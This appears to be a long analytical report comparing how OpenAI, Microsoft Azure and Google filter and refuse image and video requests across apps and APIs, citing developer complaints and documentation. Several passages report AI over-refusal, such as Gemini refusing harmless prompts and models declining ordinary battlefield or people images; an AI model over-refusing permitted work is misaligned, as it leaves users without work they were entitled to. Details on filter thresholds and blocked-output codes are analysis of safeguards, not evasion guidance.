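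The complaint is more useful than the usual report of a refusal because its error details show that the prompt passed the input filter and the block came at the output stage. ChatGPT may have avoided the block by rewriting the prompt to produce a more modest picture. The developer also had a language model rewrite the request, and the API blocked that too. But ChatGPT may have rewritten it differently, and a new picture from the same text may also get a different result.

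The size of the request may also have contributed. If one blocked picture makes a whole request fail, a request for six pictures is much more likely to fail than a request for one. At a hypothetical block rate of 10% per picture, with each picture blocked independently, a request for six would fail 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The API evidently doesn't always work this way, because the same developer has also had requests in which only some of the pictures were missing.

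Such reports are anecdotal and can't show whether ChatGPT or the API refuses more often, because people who get a picture from the API after ChatGPT refuses have little reason to start a thread about it.

The developers' reports are weak evidence against the assumption that the API must be looser because it can run without a chat model. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the filters caused most of the wrongful refusals of human testers' erotic prompts, so a slightly stricter filter on the API could add more refusals of this kind of content than the missing chat model removes. If the developers are right, the difference from ChatGPT is also harder to explain by age, because adults should have received similar treatment in ChatGPT and the API if `low` were simply the adult setting.

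### Software that sits between OpenAI and the end user

Many people use the model through a product whose developer has already chosen the `moderation` value. When OpenAI launched `gpt-image-1`, it announced that Adobe would offer the model in its Firefly and Express apps, and that the design company Canva was exploring ways to use it in tools for its 230 million users. Users of such products usually can't see which value the product sends.

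An add-on for other software can change the default in the same way. In ComfyUI, for example, people build image workflows by connecting boxes on a screen, and one of those boxes can call OpenAI's API. If the box's programmer makes `low` the starting value, everyone who leaves it unchanged gets `low`, although OpenAI's own default is still `auto`. Most of these users may never know that they have a looser filter.

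Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, changes the default in the opposite direction by adding its own filter, Azure AI Content Safety, to OpenAI's safeguards for `gpt-image-2`. Microsoft's default safety settings cover risks including hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and apply to all models in Foundry, its catalog of AI models, except audio models. Microsoft also moderates the inputs and outputs of all image generation models it offers through Azure.

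Two filters in a row block at least as much as either would alone. In a made-up example, suppose OpenAI's filter wrongly blocks 4% of a publisher's requests and Microsoft's wrongly blocks 3%. Together they wrongly block 4% if Microsoft's filter blocks only pictures that OpenAI's would also block, and 7% if the two never block the same picture. At the same OpenAI setting, Azure's default is therefore at least as strict as OpenAI's API, though how much stricter depends on the overlap between the filters.

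Azure customers also have to apply to Microsoft to opt out of its content filtering, rather than just changing a word in a request. Approval wouldn't necessarily affect OpenAI's safeguards, which are a separate part of the deployment. Access to the model was initially more restricted on Azure, too. According to Microsoft's *Unveiling GPT-image-1*, it was available at first only to customers in a program that required an application.

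Azure has a separate rule for photorealistic images of minors, which it blocks by default whether or not the scene is harmful. Customers can request access, and Microsoft automatically approves those on its enterprise tier. If the publisher's battlefield included a photorealistic drummer boy, an enterprise customer could generate him without waiting for a decision, while a smaller firm would first need Microsoft's approval.

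## Images of people in Google's Imagen and the Gemini app, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to the Gemini app, Google stopped the app from making pictures of people. The app began making them again in August. The feature had launched on Imagen 2, part of a family of image models that Google also sold to developers through Vertex AI, the predecessor of its Agent Platform. In the months after August, some developers found that they couldn't get a picture of an ordinary adult from Imagen on Vertex AI, although Vertex AI offered settings that the app didn't show its users.

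The pause followed complaints about historical pictures. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) gives as examples Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples generated in response to requests for straight ones. Quartz also reported images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported the pause on 22 February.

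### What Google blamed

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

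The refusals are over-refusal. The historical pictures are a different kind of failure, because the app produced an image that did not match the user's description. Raghavan wrote that the same tuning was meant to prevent violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, so Google was adjusting for safety and diversity together.

Raghavan blamed the tuning of the Gemini feature. He called the app a product separate from "our underlying AI models" and mentioned Imagen 2 only as the model the feature was built on. He didn't explain what the tuning consisted of or which model had become too cautious. It could have been the chat model, or a version of Imagen 2 that Google had adjusted for the app. If it was an adjusted Imagen 2, the app and Vertex AI would have been running different weights.

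His account has some outside support. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI specialist Peter Gostev had seen the instructions behind the feature two weeks earlier. He observed that when Google modified a user's prompt, it added explicit mentions of different ethnicities. Such a rewrite happens before the image model receives the prompt and would produce the historical errors even if Imagen 2 worked perfectly. OpenAI had used a similar technique with DALL·E in 2022.

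This is one person's observation, and Google had a commercial reason to avoid blaming a model it was selling to businesses. Sending the same prompts to Imagen 2 outside the app would have been a good test, but Raghavan reported no such comparison. His explanation of the historical errors is still the more likely one. His explanation of the refusals is harder to judge because Gostev's observation does not concern them.

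In January 2025, Google also brought prompt rewriting to developers. It released a version of Imagen 3 on Vertex AI that uses a language model to add detail to prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. The rewriter is on by default, but developers can turn it off.

### Whether other surfaces kept making people

Raghavan announced a pause for Gemini and did not mention Vertex AI or ImageFX, Google's experimental website for image generation. If those two services continued to generate images of people, Google would have allowed such images there and blocked them in Gemini for six months, even though the same model family was behind all three.

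The evidence suggests that at least some Vertex AI customers could still generate people. On 9 April 2024, during the pause, Google Cloud released a new version of Imagen 2 with a "person/face setting" that customers could configure. This setting would have been of little use if nobody could generate people. But Google may have restricted most customers to the value that excludes people, and the release notes don't list who could use the other values.

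Google also restricted access to the models. Its undated form, *Imagen on Vertex AI Access Request*, described Imagen 2 as generally available "with allowlist depending on your use case". An allowlist is a list of customers approved for access. Imagen 3 had its own limited allowlist. The form asked applicants about their industry, intended use and expected number of images per month. Google Cloud still required approval for Imagen 2 in December 2024, after the pause. So if Vertex AI offered images of people during the pause, it probably offered them only to customers whom Google had checked.

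Whether ImageFX kept making people is unsettled, because no dated source establishes it either way.

### Filter levels and the people setting

Developers who used Imagen on Vertex AI had two main safety controls. The table follows Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*.

| Parameter | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `safetySetting` | `block_low_and_above` | Blocks the most images |
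| `safetySetting` | `block_medium_and_above` | Default; a middle threshold |
| `safetySetting` | `block_only_high` | Blocks the fewest images and may let through more objectionable ones |
| `personGeneration` | `dont_allow` | No people or faces |
| `personGeneration` | `allow_adult` | Adults only; default for most models |
| `personGeneration` | `allow_all` | People of all ages; default for Imagen 4 |

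The two controls work independently. `safetySetting` sets the threshold for blocking potentially harmful content, while `personGeneration` determines whether images, even harmless ones, can include people. The publisher's image of wounded soldiers on a battlefield might be blocked at the default filter level but allowed at `block_only_high`. With `dont_allow`, it would be blocked at every filter level because it shows people. Adding a child, such as a drummer boy, would require `allow_all`.

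Google enforced the ban on images of people by checking the finished image. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists a block code for a person or face that the request settings don't allow, and the code applies only to image output. A prompt for an empty street could therefore fail if the model added a pedestrian.

The documentation is less clear about how freely customers could change the filter level. According to the guidelines, developers can choose it with `safetySetting`, but customers should ask their Google Cloud account team for the ability to modify a threshold. Firebase's *ImagenSafetyFilterLevel*, a reference page for Google's app-building toolkit, includes a fourth level, absent from the guidelines, that turns off "all optional safety filters". The word "optional" implies that other filters stayed on.

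Google's documentation is also unclear about celebrities. The settings page includes them among the adults that `allow_adult` permits, but the guidelines list a filter that detects photorealistic celebrities in prompts and images. Google may have meant to allow a cartoon of a film star and block a realistic portrait, though neither page explains this.

Developers could also request scores for twelve categories, including violence and "War & Conflict", rounded to one decimal place. But Google left out the scores of blocked pictures, so a publisher whose battlefield picture was blocked couldn't see how it had scored. Google scored some categories, such as health, without filtering on them.

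### Developers who couldn't generate an adult

Choosing `allow_all` was not always enough to allow images of children. The block code for children applies when either the request settings or the allowlist does not permit them. In *user is not allowlisted*, manish-sharma posted an error message stating that neither the project nor the user had approval to turn off the child detection filter.

More surprisingly, requests for images of adults also failed. In the forum thread *Imagen 3*, Rival117 had been using the model for three weeks when requests with `allow_adult` began to fail consistently. According to the error message, images containing people were "currently an allowlist-only feature", and the developer should contact a Google representative. Rival117 asked how to find one, and a reply pointed to the request form. Another developer filled it in but received no confirmation, and a later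 poster found that the link no longer worked.

In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a thread started by mkcoder, one participant ran something close to a controlled test on Vertex AI, with the filter at its most lenient documented level, `block_only_high`, and `personGeneration` set to `allow_adult`. A request for a dog walking in a sunny park succeeded. When the participant added a man in a jogging suit walking the dog, the request failed, and the error again gave the allowlist as the reason. Changing the filter level would not have helped, since neither request was violent or sexual.

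mkcoder's own request in that thread failed for a different reason. It asked for a close-up of a man in a suit with a very common name, and the error contained the code for a celebrity in the prompt. That looks like an ordinary false positive, perhaps because several well-known people have had the same name. Anyone counting failed requests for people would have to separate such cases from missing approvals.

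Another participant, already on the allowlist, had generated images of adults for weeks before every call began to fail. This developer guessed that Google had reset the list when it made Imagen generally available. The guess fits the order of events. Google's *Vertex AI customers can generate media with Imagen 3 and Veo* (2024) announced on 3 December that all Google Cloud customers would get access from the following week, and Google Cloud removed the approval requirement on 10 December. Until then, Google could decide on access to the model and permission to depict people in a single review. Once anyone could use the model, it may have wanted a separate review for depicting people. But the posts in the thread are undated, so it's unclear whether the failures began in December.

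A screenshot that carssifier-admi posted in *Image editing failed* gives a firmer date. The file is dated 23 March 2025 and shows a message from Google that the adults-only option was "not available to you". The request combined Imagen 3 with a reference image, a feature that Google had released only to approved customers the previous December, so the case may not represent ordinary generation. In *How to enable Person and face generation via vertexai api*, another developer had applied for permission to generate people and faces a month or two earlier and had heard nothing.

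The error messages in these threads confirm that the restriction existed. The threads are not enough to estimate how common the problem was, and Google published no figures on applications or approvals.

Google later seems to have dropped the approval requirement for adults. The settings page lists `allow_adult` as the default for most models and does not mention approval. In the guidelines, the code for a person or face refers only to the request settings, while the code for a child still refers to allowlisting. The release notes do not record the start or end of the restriction on adults.

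### People return to the Gemini app

Google announced in August 2024 that the Gemini app would generate images of people again, using Imagen 3. English-language users of the paid Gemini plans would get the feature first. Quartz quotes Dave Citron, a senior director of product management at Google, who credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming. The app still would not generate images of photorealistic, identifiable individuals, minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

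| Request | Gemini app after the return | Imagen 3 on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Allowed, at first for some paying users | Allowed by the settings, but some projects lacked approval |
| Child | Excluded | Possible with `allow_all` and approval |
| Photorealistic, identifiable person | Excluded | Filter for photorealistic celebrities |

A paying subscriber could ask the app for an image of a man walking his dog, but a developer without approval couldn't get one from the API, even with the safety filter set to `block_only_high`. For that developer, the API's ban on people covered ordinary adults as well as everyone the app excluded. The API was therefore stricter than the app about images of people, even if its violence filter was looser.

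For pictures of children, the app could be the stricter surface. A schoolbook publisher with approval for all ages could generate a classroom full of pupils on Vertex AI, which no subscriber could do in the app. Which surface was stricter depended on the subject and on who was asking. The number of settings was a poor guide to strictness, because a developer could see all the values of `personGeneration` in the documentation and still lack permission to use them.

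One weakness of the comparison is that Google's description of the app is a statement of policy, while the evidence about Vertex AI includes actual failures. The app may also have refused some harmless requests for images of adults after August 2024, as it had in February.

### Imagen 4 and the strictest filter

Imagen 4 became generally available on Vertex AI on 14 August 2025. By default, it allowed images of people of all ages, a looser setting than that of most earlier models. Its filter was reportedly tighter. lzwjava's *Use 'BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE' Only* discusses an August 2025 error indicating that a preview version of Imagen 4 accepted only `block_low_and_above`.

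That page is an AI-generated note, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the error message it repeats. Google's official settings page doesn't confirm the limit. It says the available settings depend on the model version, but it lists all three filter levels without an exception for Imagen 4. The limit may have applied only to the preview, or only to the Gemini API, Google's other developer service, which offered a preview under the same name. The note's sample code doesn't specify which service it calls.

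If the error message was genuine, a developer using that preview could have had the most permissive setting for people and the strictest filter for harmful content. The setting for people would have allowed the drummer boy, but the battlefield around him would have been subject to that filter.

### The end of Imagen

Google retired the Imagen models in stages, on different schedules for its two developer services, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives 10 November 2025 as the shutdown date for Imagen 3 on the Gemini API. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud still listed Imagen 3 in March 2026, when it deprecated the remaining Imagen models and advised customers to migrate before 30 June. The earliest shutdown date for Imagen 4 on the Gemini API was 24 June 2026, but on 15 June Google moved the shutdown to 17 August, according to the Gemini API changelog reproduced in Tech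 Dev Notes (2026).

Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives the same date for all of Google's Imagen models, but qualifies it with "as early as". A later Thai version of the guide, Firebase's *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana*, gives 17 August without that qualification. Both guides announce the shutdown in advance, and neither confirms that it happened. Once the models are shut down, nobody can repeat the test with the man and the dog to find out how many projects lacked approval.

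The migration guide lists `personGeneration` as unsupported on the replacement models, which allow images of people by default. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* still has the control, with values for all ages, adults only and nobody. If the developer leaves it unspecified, whether to draw people is left to the model.

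## Gemini image generation in the app and in Google's APIs

Google replaced Imagen with models it markets as Nano Banana, which are versions of Gemini, its general-purpose model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card (a short technical summary) for Nano Banana 2, the model returns both pictures and text. A developer can use OpenAI's Image API without the chat model, but Nano Banana uses the same model to draw the picture and write the reply. It can therefore return a written refusal in any product or API, even when a developer has turned off every adjustable filter.

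| Marketing name | Name in developers' code | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | `gemini-2.5-flash-image` | August 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | `gemini-3-pro-image` | November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | `gemini-3.1-flash-image` | February 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-image` | July 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | `gemini-nano-banana-2.1` | By November 2026 |

9to5Google reported that developers got Nano Banana 2 as a preview when it became the Gemini app's standard image model. According to Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, Google has since replaced Nano Banana 2 with version 2.1 in the app but set no shutdown date for the older model in the API. Google Pics began switching to 2.1 on 16 November, and Gangwar expected the rollout to take up to three days. A fair comparison with the app therefore has to specify version 2.1 in the API.

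### What the app's guidelines allow

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, violence and gore, harmful factual errors, harassment and incitement, and sexually explicit material. The rule on violence covers "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional". Google's examples are excessive blood, gore or injuries, and gratuitous violence against animals. The publisher's battlefield scene, with its wounded soldiers and dead horses, comes close to both examples.

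Google also allows for context when it evaluates an output, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. A history book illustration would probably qualify, so a refusal by the app would be over-refusal by Google's own standard. But Google doesn't explain how much blood is excessive or how much the context counts, and it can't tell from a prompt whether the picture is really for a history book.

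The guidelines state Google's aims but don't explain how its filters work. Google acknowledges that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines because it responds differently each time and its training data has limits. Google doesn't say how often this happens or mention the opposite error, refusing requests that the guidelines allow.

The guidelines contain no separate rule for younger users, although Google added filters and blocked picture uploads when it opened image generation to Workspace users under 18. They also omit the exclusions Google announced for the app in August 2024, such as pictures of minors and of photorealistic, identifiable people. Google may have dropped those exclusions since then, or may still enforce them without listing them in the guidelines.

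App users and developers both have to follow Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. In its safety guide for Gemini images, Google Cloud summarizes the policy as a ban on content involving child sexual abuse, violent extremism, intimate images made without consent, self-harm, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Gore isn't in the summary, so a gory picture for a horror game could break the app's guidelines but none of the rules that Google Cloud lists for developers.

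### Categories and thresholds for developers

Google gives developers separate filters for several kinds of harm. The table combines the categories from Google's Gemini API guide and Google Cloud's reference for its own platform.

| Category | Gemini API | Agent Platform | Separate image category on Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
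| Sexually explicit content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak (prompts designed to get past safety filters) | Yes | Yes | No |

There is no category for violence or gore. "Dangerous content" means content that promotes or enables dangerous activities, and a painting of the aftermath of a cavalry charge does neither. The publisher therefore has no obvious setting to change if a violence filter blocks the battlefield image. Imagen had a single filter level for harmful content in general.

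On the Gemini API, each category has four possible thresholds:

| Value | Name in AI Studio | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `off` | Off | Turns off the filter |
| `block_only_high` | Block few | Blocks content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| `block_medium_and_above` | Block some | Blocks medium or high probability |
| `block_low_and_above` | Block most | Blocks low, medium or high probability |

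AI Studio is Google's website for trying out its models. The developer can choose one of four settings for each of the five categories independently, which gives 1,024 combinations (4⁵), compared with two values at OpenAI. These combinations may not all affect the picture differently.

The adjustable safety filters are `off` by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including the whole Nano Banana family. Google cites "the model's inherent safety" as the reason and calls the filters "additional". It claims the model's default behavior covers most uses and advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it.

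The cloud platform has the same default. Google Cloud's filter guide lists `OFF` as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a sample request further down labels `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default, probably because it was written for older models. In Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the default is the Gemini model plus non-configurable filters, which is consistent with `OFF`.

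### What `off` leaves on

`BLOCK_NONE`, another value on the cloud platform, is easy to confuse with `OFF`. Both let content through regardless of its score, but only `BLOCK_NONE` returns the classifier's scores, which the developer can use to moderate the content independently. For example, a school publisher could hold anything with a medium or high score for an editor to review.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, recommends `BLOCK_NONE` to developers who have their own moderation. But Google Cloud restricts the value in generally available models, so not every customer can use it. `OFF` lets through just as much content without this restriction, and Google doesn't explain the difference. The restriction may date from when the filters were on by default and `BLOCK_NONE` was a way around them. The threshold list for the Gemini API doesn't include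 `BLOCK_NONE`.

Neither value affects the fixed protections, which Google describes differently in three places. For the Gemini API, it gives content that endangers children as an example. In the guide for app developers, it adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. On the cloud platform, the fixed filters for text block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. All three descriptions include protection of children, but none gives the full list.

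Google Cloud explains that its filters act as a barrier and don't directly influence the model's behavior. When a filter blocks a response, the model gets no feedback. If the model's training leads it to decline a request, it will presumably decline just as often with the filters off.

Google Cloud's image guide also lists the image-specific blocks `IMAGE_SAFETY` and `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` among the reasons a response may end without a picture. It doesn't tie either one to an adjustable category. Two kinds of filter may therefore still block a picture when a developer has every setting at `OFF`, and the model can also refuse the request.

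### One failed request

The publisher's software might send the battlefield prompt to Nano Banana 2 on the Agent Platform with every adjustable filter off and get no picture back. The response normally includes a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped. The table combines Google Cloud's image guide with the definitions in Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*.

| What comes back | What it points to | What might help |
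|---|---|---|
| A text reply declining the request, with the finish reason `STOP` | The model itself refused | Different wording or a different model |
| `PromptFeedback` with a block reason | An input filter blocked the prompt | Different wording |
| `IMAGE_SAFETY` | An output filter found a safety violation in the generated picture | Another attempt, since the next picture will differ |
| `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | An output filter found other prohibited content in the picture | Perhaps another attempt |
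| `SAFETY` | An adjustable filter blocked the response | A looser threshold |
| A "recitation" reason | The response may reproduce existing material | A more original request |
| A "no image" reason | The model should have made a picture but didn't | Unclear |

With all the adjustable filters off, `SAFETY` shouldn't appear. If it does, the software has probably failed to send the settings properly.

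A refusal marked `STOP` is easier to miss because replies that end normally have the same finish reason. Software that looks only for errors will count the refusal as a success. The publisher would receive a polite sentence instead of the battlefield picture, with no error in the logs. Anyone counting failures has to check both the finish reason and whether a picture arrived.

With all filters off, TKR_Josh got the stock refusals described earlier after asking for a cartoon character firing a gun. The posts don't include a finish reason, which might have shown whether the model itself or a separate safeguard declined the request.

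When a filter blocks a request in the Gemini API, the call fails with an HTTP 400 error and one of four codes. Three of them (`jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist`) mean that the filter blocked the input. The fourth, `safety`, can refer to the input or the response, so the publisher might not learn whether the prompt or the finished picture triggered the filter. On the cloud platform, a blocked input and a blocked response would appear in different fields.

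### Codes for children, celebrities, sexual content and violence

Google Cloud's image guide also lists numerical codes that identify the kind of content a filter found. Seven of the categories have different codes for prompts and for pictures, including these four:

| Category | Code for a blocked prompt | Code for a blocked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 58061214 | 17301594 |
| Celebrity | 29310472 | 15236754 |
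| Sexual | 90789179 | 63429089 or 43188360 |
| Violence | 61493863 | 56562880 |

Google's sample error message contains the code 56562880. If the publisher received that code, it would mean that the prompt had passed and the filter had flagged the finished picture for violence.

Some categories apply at only one stage. The filters for dangerous content, toxic language, vulgar language and personal information check only the prompt. The filter for people and faces checks only the picture, as with Imagen.

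The violence codes show that Google Cloud filters images for violence, even though developers have no violence category to adjust. Google says the codes depend on the filters a developer configures but doesn't explain which setting controls which code. The entries for children and faces match those in Imagen's guidelines, so Google may have carried the table over from the older models. If so, developers might never see some of these codes with Nano Banana.

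Google's rules for celebrities are hard to reconcile. The code table describes a filter for photorealistic celebrities, but the cloud API also has a setting for "prominent people", and according to Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*, the model allows them if the developer doesn't choose a value. Google explains in another reference that the general setting for people takes precedence, so blocking all people also blocks celebrities. Perhaps the celebrity filter acts only when a developer blocks prominent people, or when a picture of one also breaks a policy. If the app still excludes photorealistic, identifiable people, the API's default is looser for celebrities than the app's.

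### Which filters judge the picture

Google confirms that some adjustable filters check images, but only on its cloud platform. The platform's reference defines four categories specifically for images: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. The definitions of the older categories refer to "content", which could mean text alone or text and pictures.

The other documents don't make clear what the older categories cover. Google Cloud's filter guide applies only to models that generate text and refers readers elsewhere for other models. Its `OFF` default is therefore documented for text, and Google Cloud doesn't give a default for the four image categories. Google's guide for app developers includes Nano Banana 2.1, 2, 2 Lite and Pro among the models that support safety settings, but it lists none of the image categories. The Gemini API guide doesn't list them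 either, and all its examples are text requests.

So on the Gemini API, the publisher can't assume that a stricter setting for sexually explicit content applies to the generated image. It may apply only to the prompt and any accompanying text. TKR_Josh reported that AI Studio had no adjustable settings for generated images, yet seemed to refuse less than Vertex AI. TKR_Josh later edited the post to say that the image settings had disappeared from Vertex AI too. The cloud API reference still includes the image categories, so Google may have removed the settings only from the website where developers try out the models.

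### Developer reports in both directions

In the forum thread *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a developer reported using Nano Banana to edit a harmless magazine cover. The edit worked in the Gemini app, in AI Studio and in Vertex Studio, the cloud platform's website for trying out models, but the Vertex API blocked the same picture as `IMAGE_SAFETY`. The developer tried a few dozen times with `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, `BLOCK_NONE` and `OFF`, and the sample code turns off all eight text and image categories. The developer later found a second picture that the app accepted and the API blocked.

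This report is unverified, and the thread doesn't include the pictures. If the report is accurate, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the API blocked half of all attempts at random, 24 attempts in a row would all fail about once in 17 million times (2²⁴). The block presumably came from a filter that the developer couldn't adjust, because the only rating the API returned was "low", which should pass at `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` or any looser setting.

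The developer assumed that the app must have the strictest moderation, but its lack of safety settings doesn't show that, because a fixed filter can be lenient. Vertex Studio is part of the cloud platform and accepted the picture, so a difference between the app and the platform doesn't fully explain the case. Vertex Studio may have sent the request with different options or to a different version of the model. The developer also suspected a mistake in the calls.

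In a second thread, *Gemini Image API PROHIBITED CONTENT While working in chat*, one participant complained that the API flagged 30% of requests for business software advertisements as prohibited content. In Google Cloud's guide for text models, the code `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` belongs to a filter that customers cannot adjust, and it usually means child sexual abuse material. If the code means the same for images, applying it to a software advertisement is a startling mistake, but it may have a broader meaning there. The participant doesn't give the number of requests, so the 30% could be three out of ten.

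In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, the developer Yash0314 describes the opposite case. Yash0314's users were able to make borderline explicit pictures with the first Nano Banana model, even though the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content were set to the strictest threshold. The list of safety ratings was empty. When Yash0314 sent the same input to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filters blocked it.

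Yash0314 took this as a sign that the filters worked on the older model but not on the image model. The ratings don't quite support that. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a high probability for dangerous content, medium for harassment, low for hate speech and negligible for sexually explicit content. The filter for sexually explicit content, which was Yash0314's concern, wasn't triggered on either model. The Gemini 2.0 Flash ratings could also be for a text reply, in which case they wouldn't show how the filters handle images.

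The code also left out the four image categories. If the older categories apply only to text, that would explain the empty ratings, and the developer's strict settings had no effect on the pictures. Someone in the thread suggested trying looser thresholds to see whether any ratings would appear. Yash0314 was considering running each input through Gemini 2.0 Flash first, which would have doubled the cost and the waiting time.

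The opposite complaints about the magazine cover and the borderline pictures could have the same cause. If a fixed image filter makes most of the decisions and the adjustable settings have little effect on pictures, then turning the settings off won't unblock a harmless cover, and turning them up won't stop a borderline picture. This is speculative, since the reports may concern different models and different versions of the filters, and each could come from an ordinary bug.

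A filter that developers can't configure could also explain why behavior changes without a change in settings, as in the earlier complaint about fashion images on Nano Banana Pro. Google Cloud states that it doesn't update the configurable filters for a model version after release. If that holds for image models, a filter that starts blocking clothing it used to allow is probably not configurable.

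### Model cards without safety figures

Google's model cards for Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro do not include error rates like those OpenAI publishes, so they do not compare error rates between the app and the APIs.

Both cards report quality precisely. Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana 2 gives Elo scores, which rank models by how often human judges prefer one picture to another. Nano Banana 2 scored 1,073 ± 5 for overall preference, and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 1,047. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 26 points means judges would choose Google's picture about 54% of the time.

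Google DeepMind describes how it evaluated safety but not the results. It ran automated and human evaluations during and after training, had specialist teams try to provoke violations, and used evaluators from outside the development team. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, uses almost identical wording. Both cards mention efforts to reduce false positives and negatives in the company's automated evaluations, but this doesn't show how often the filters themselves are wrong.

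The card for Nano Banana 2 refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the model it is based on, for more on content safety. Any results there would describe a different model. The policy areas in the two image cards are child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. Gore is not included, so even a good overall result might not show how the model handles battlefield scenes.

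Both cards list safety filtering among the "product-level mitigations". If Google filters each product separately, a single error rate for the model couldn't describe the app and both APIs. Google would have to publish a rate for each, along with the settings it used.

Clubic's account of the Nano Banana 2.1 model card likewise covers only quality. The new model scores 1,050 for generating images from text, compared with 990 for Nano Banana 2 and 935 for Pro. These are Google's own figures. Clubic cites the news site Decrypt as noting that no independent test was available when the model came out.

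## Video generation: Sora 2 and Veo

OpenAI's API for Sora 2, its 2025 video model, had stricter written rules than the Sora app, especially for videos of real people. Google's rules for its video models, Veo and Omni, are harder to rank by strictness because they depend on the service and on whether a request starts from text or a picture. All three models make short clips with sound. A user can also supply a picture as the first frame, which can determine exactly who appears in the clip.

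### What the Sora app and the API allowed

OpenAI offered Sora 2 on sora.com and in an iPhone app with a social feed before it opened the API. The table takes the app's launch rules from OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app's later rules from OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), and the developer rules from *Video generation with Sora*, a guide OpenAI keeps online for reference. The entry on copyrighted characters in the app comes from eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

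| Subject | Sora app | Sora API |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | Only with consent through the "cameo" feature; by March 2026 also from uploaded photos | Blocked |
| Public figures | Blocked unless they used the cameo feature themselves | Blocked |
| Uploaded pictures with faces | No photorealistic people at launch; allowed by March 2026 after a statement of consent | Rejected |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed at launch unless the rights holder had opted out | Rejected |
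| Material unsuitable for under-18s | Stricter limits for users who might be under 18 | Blocked for everyone |

The Sora API treated every end user as a possible teenager. OpenAI planned a setting to lift this limit, but the guide still describes it as a future feature even though the API has closed. Sora's limit makes it slightly more plausible that the default in OpenAI's image API also treats every end user as a possible teenager, although the image API offered a looser setting from the start.

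If the publisher had wanted a video of the battlefield, Sora 2 would have applied a looser filter to an adult using the app than to a developer using the API. OpenAI doesn't explain how much blood either filter allowed. It also applied its under-18 standard to the app's public feed, so an adult could make a clip that the feed wouldn't show.

The app and the API may have differed on copyrighted characters only briefly. Within days of the app's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over characters, under a system closer to opting in. The API's ban on such characters was in force by 7 October 2025, when the design company FLORA passed it on to its own customers in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), and the app may already have been moving towards the same rule.

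OpenAI may have labeled API videos less strictly. It announced a visible moving watermark for videos downloaded from sora.com and the app, but did not mention one for the API. If API videos had no visible watermark, people could more easily have passed them off as real footage, so the restrictions on depicting real people would have mattered more there.

### How consent worked in the app

The cameo feature, which OpenAI later renamed Characters, captured a user's appearance and voice. The user decided who could put them in a video and could withdraw that permission. They could also see and delete any video that featured them, including other people's drafts. OpenAI ran extra classifiers on videos of real people to catch non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and material useful for fraud.

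If the publisher wanted a historian to introduce the book on video, the historian could create a character in the app and let the publisher use it. Through the API, the publisher could only send a photo of the historian. A classifier can detect the face in that photo, but it can't determine whether the historian has agreed to appear.

Under the threshold formula, this can justify different decisions about videos that look identical. Here *p* is the probability that the person has not consented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of uploaded portraits and 0.5% of characters lack consent, and that a video made without consent is fifty times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking is then the better choice when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%, so the company should block the portraits and allow the characters.

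An API without a consent feature has to block more than an app with one, but that doesn't justify a complete ban. By March 2026, OpenAI let app users upload photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. It took their word for this, but applied stricter filters to these uploads than to characters, and even stricter ones to pictures of children. OpenAI could have asked developers for the same declaration.

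The API had its own characters feature, which was meant for animals, mascots and objects and blocked human likenesses "by default". OpenAI made exceptions for some API customers, in a process similar to an allowlist. Developers who wanted to use a human likeness had to ask OpenAI whether they were eligible.

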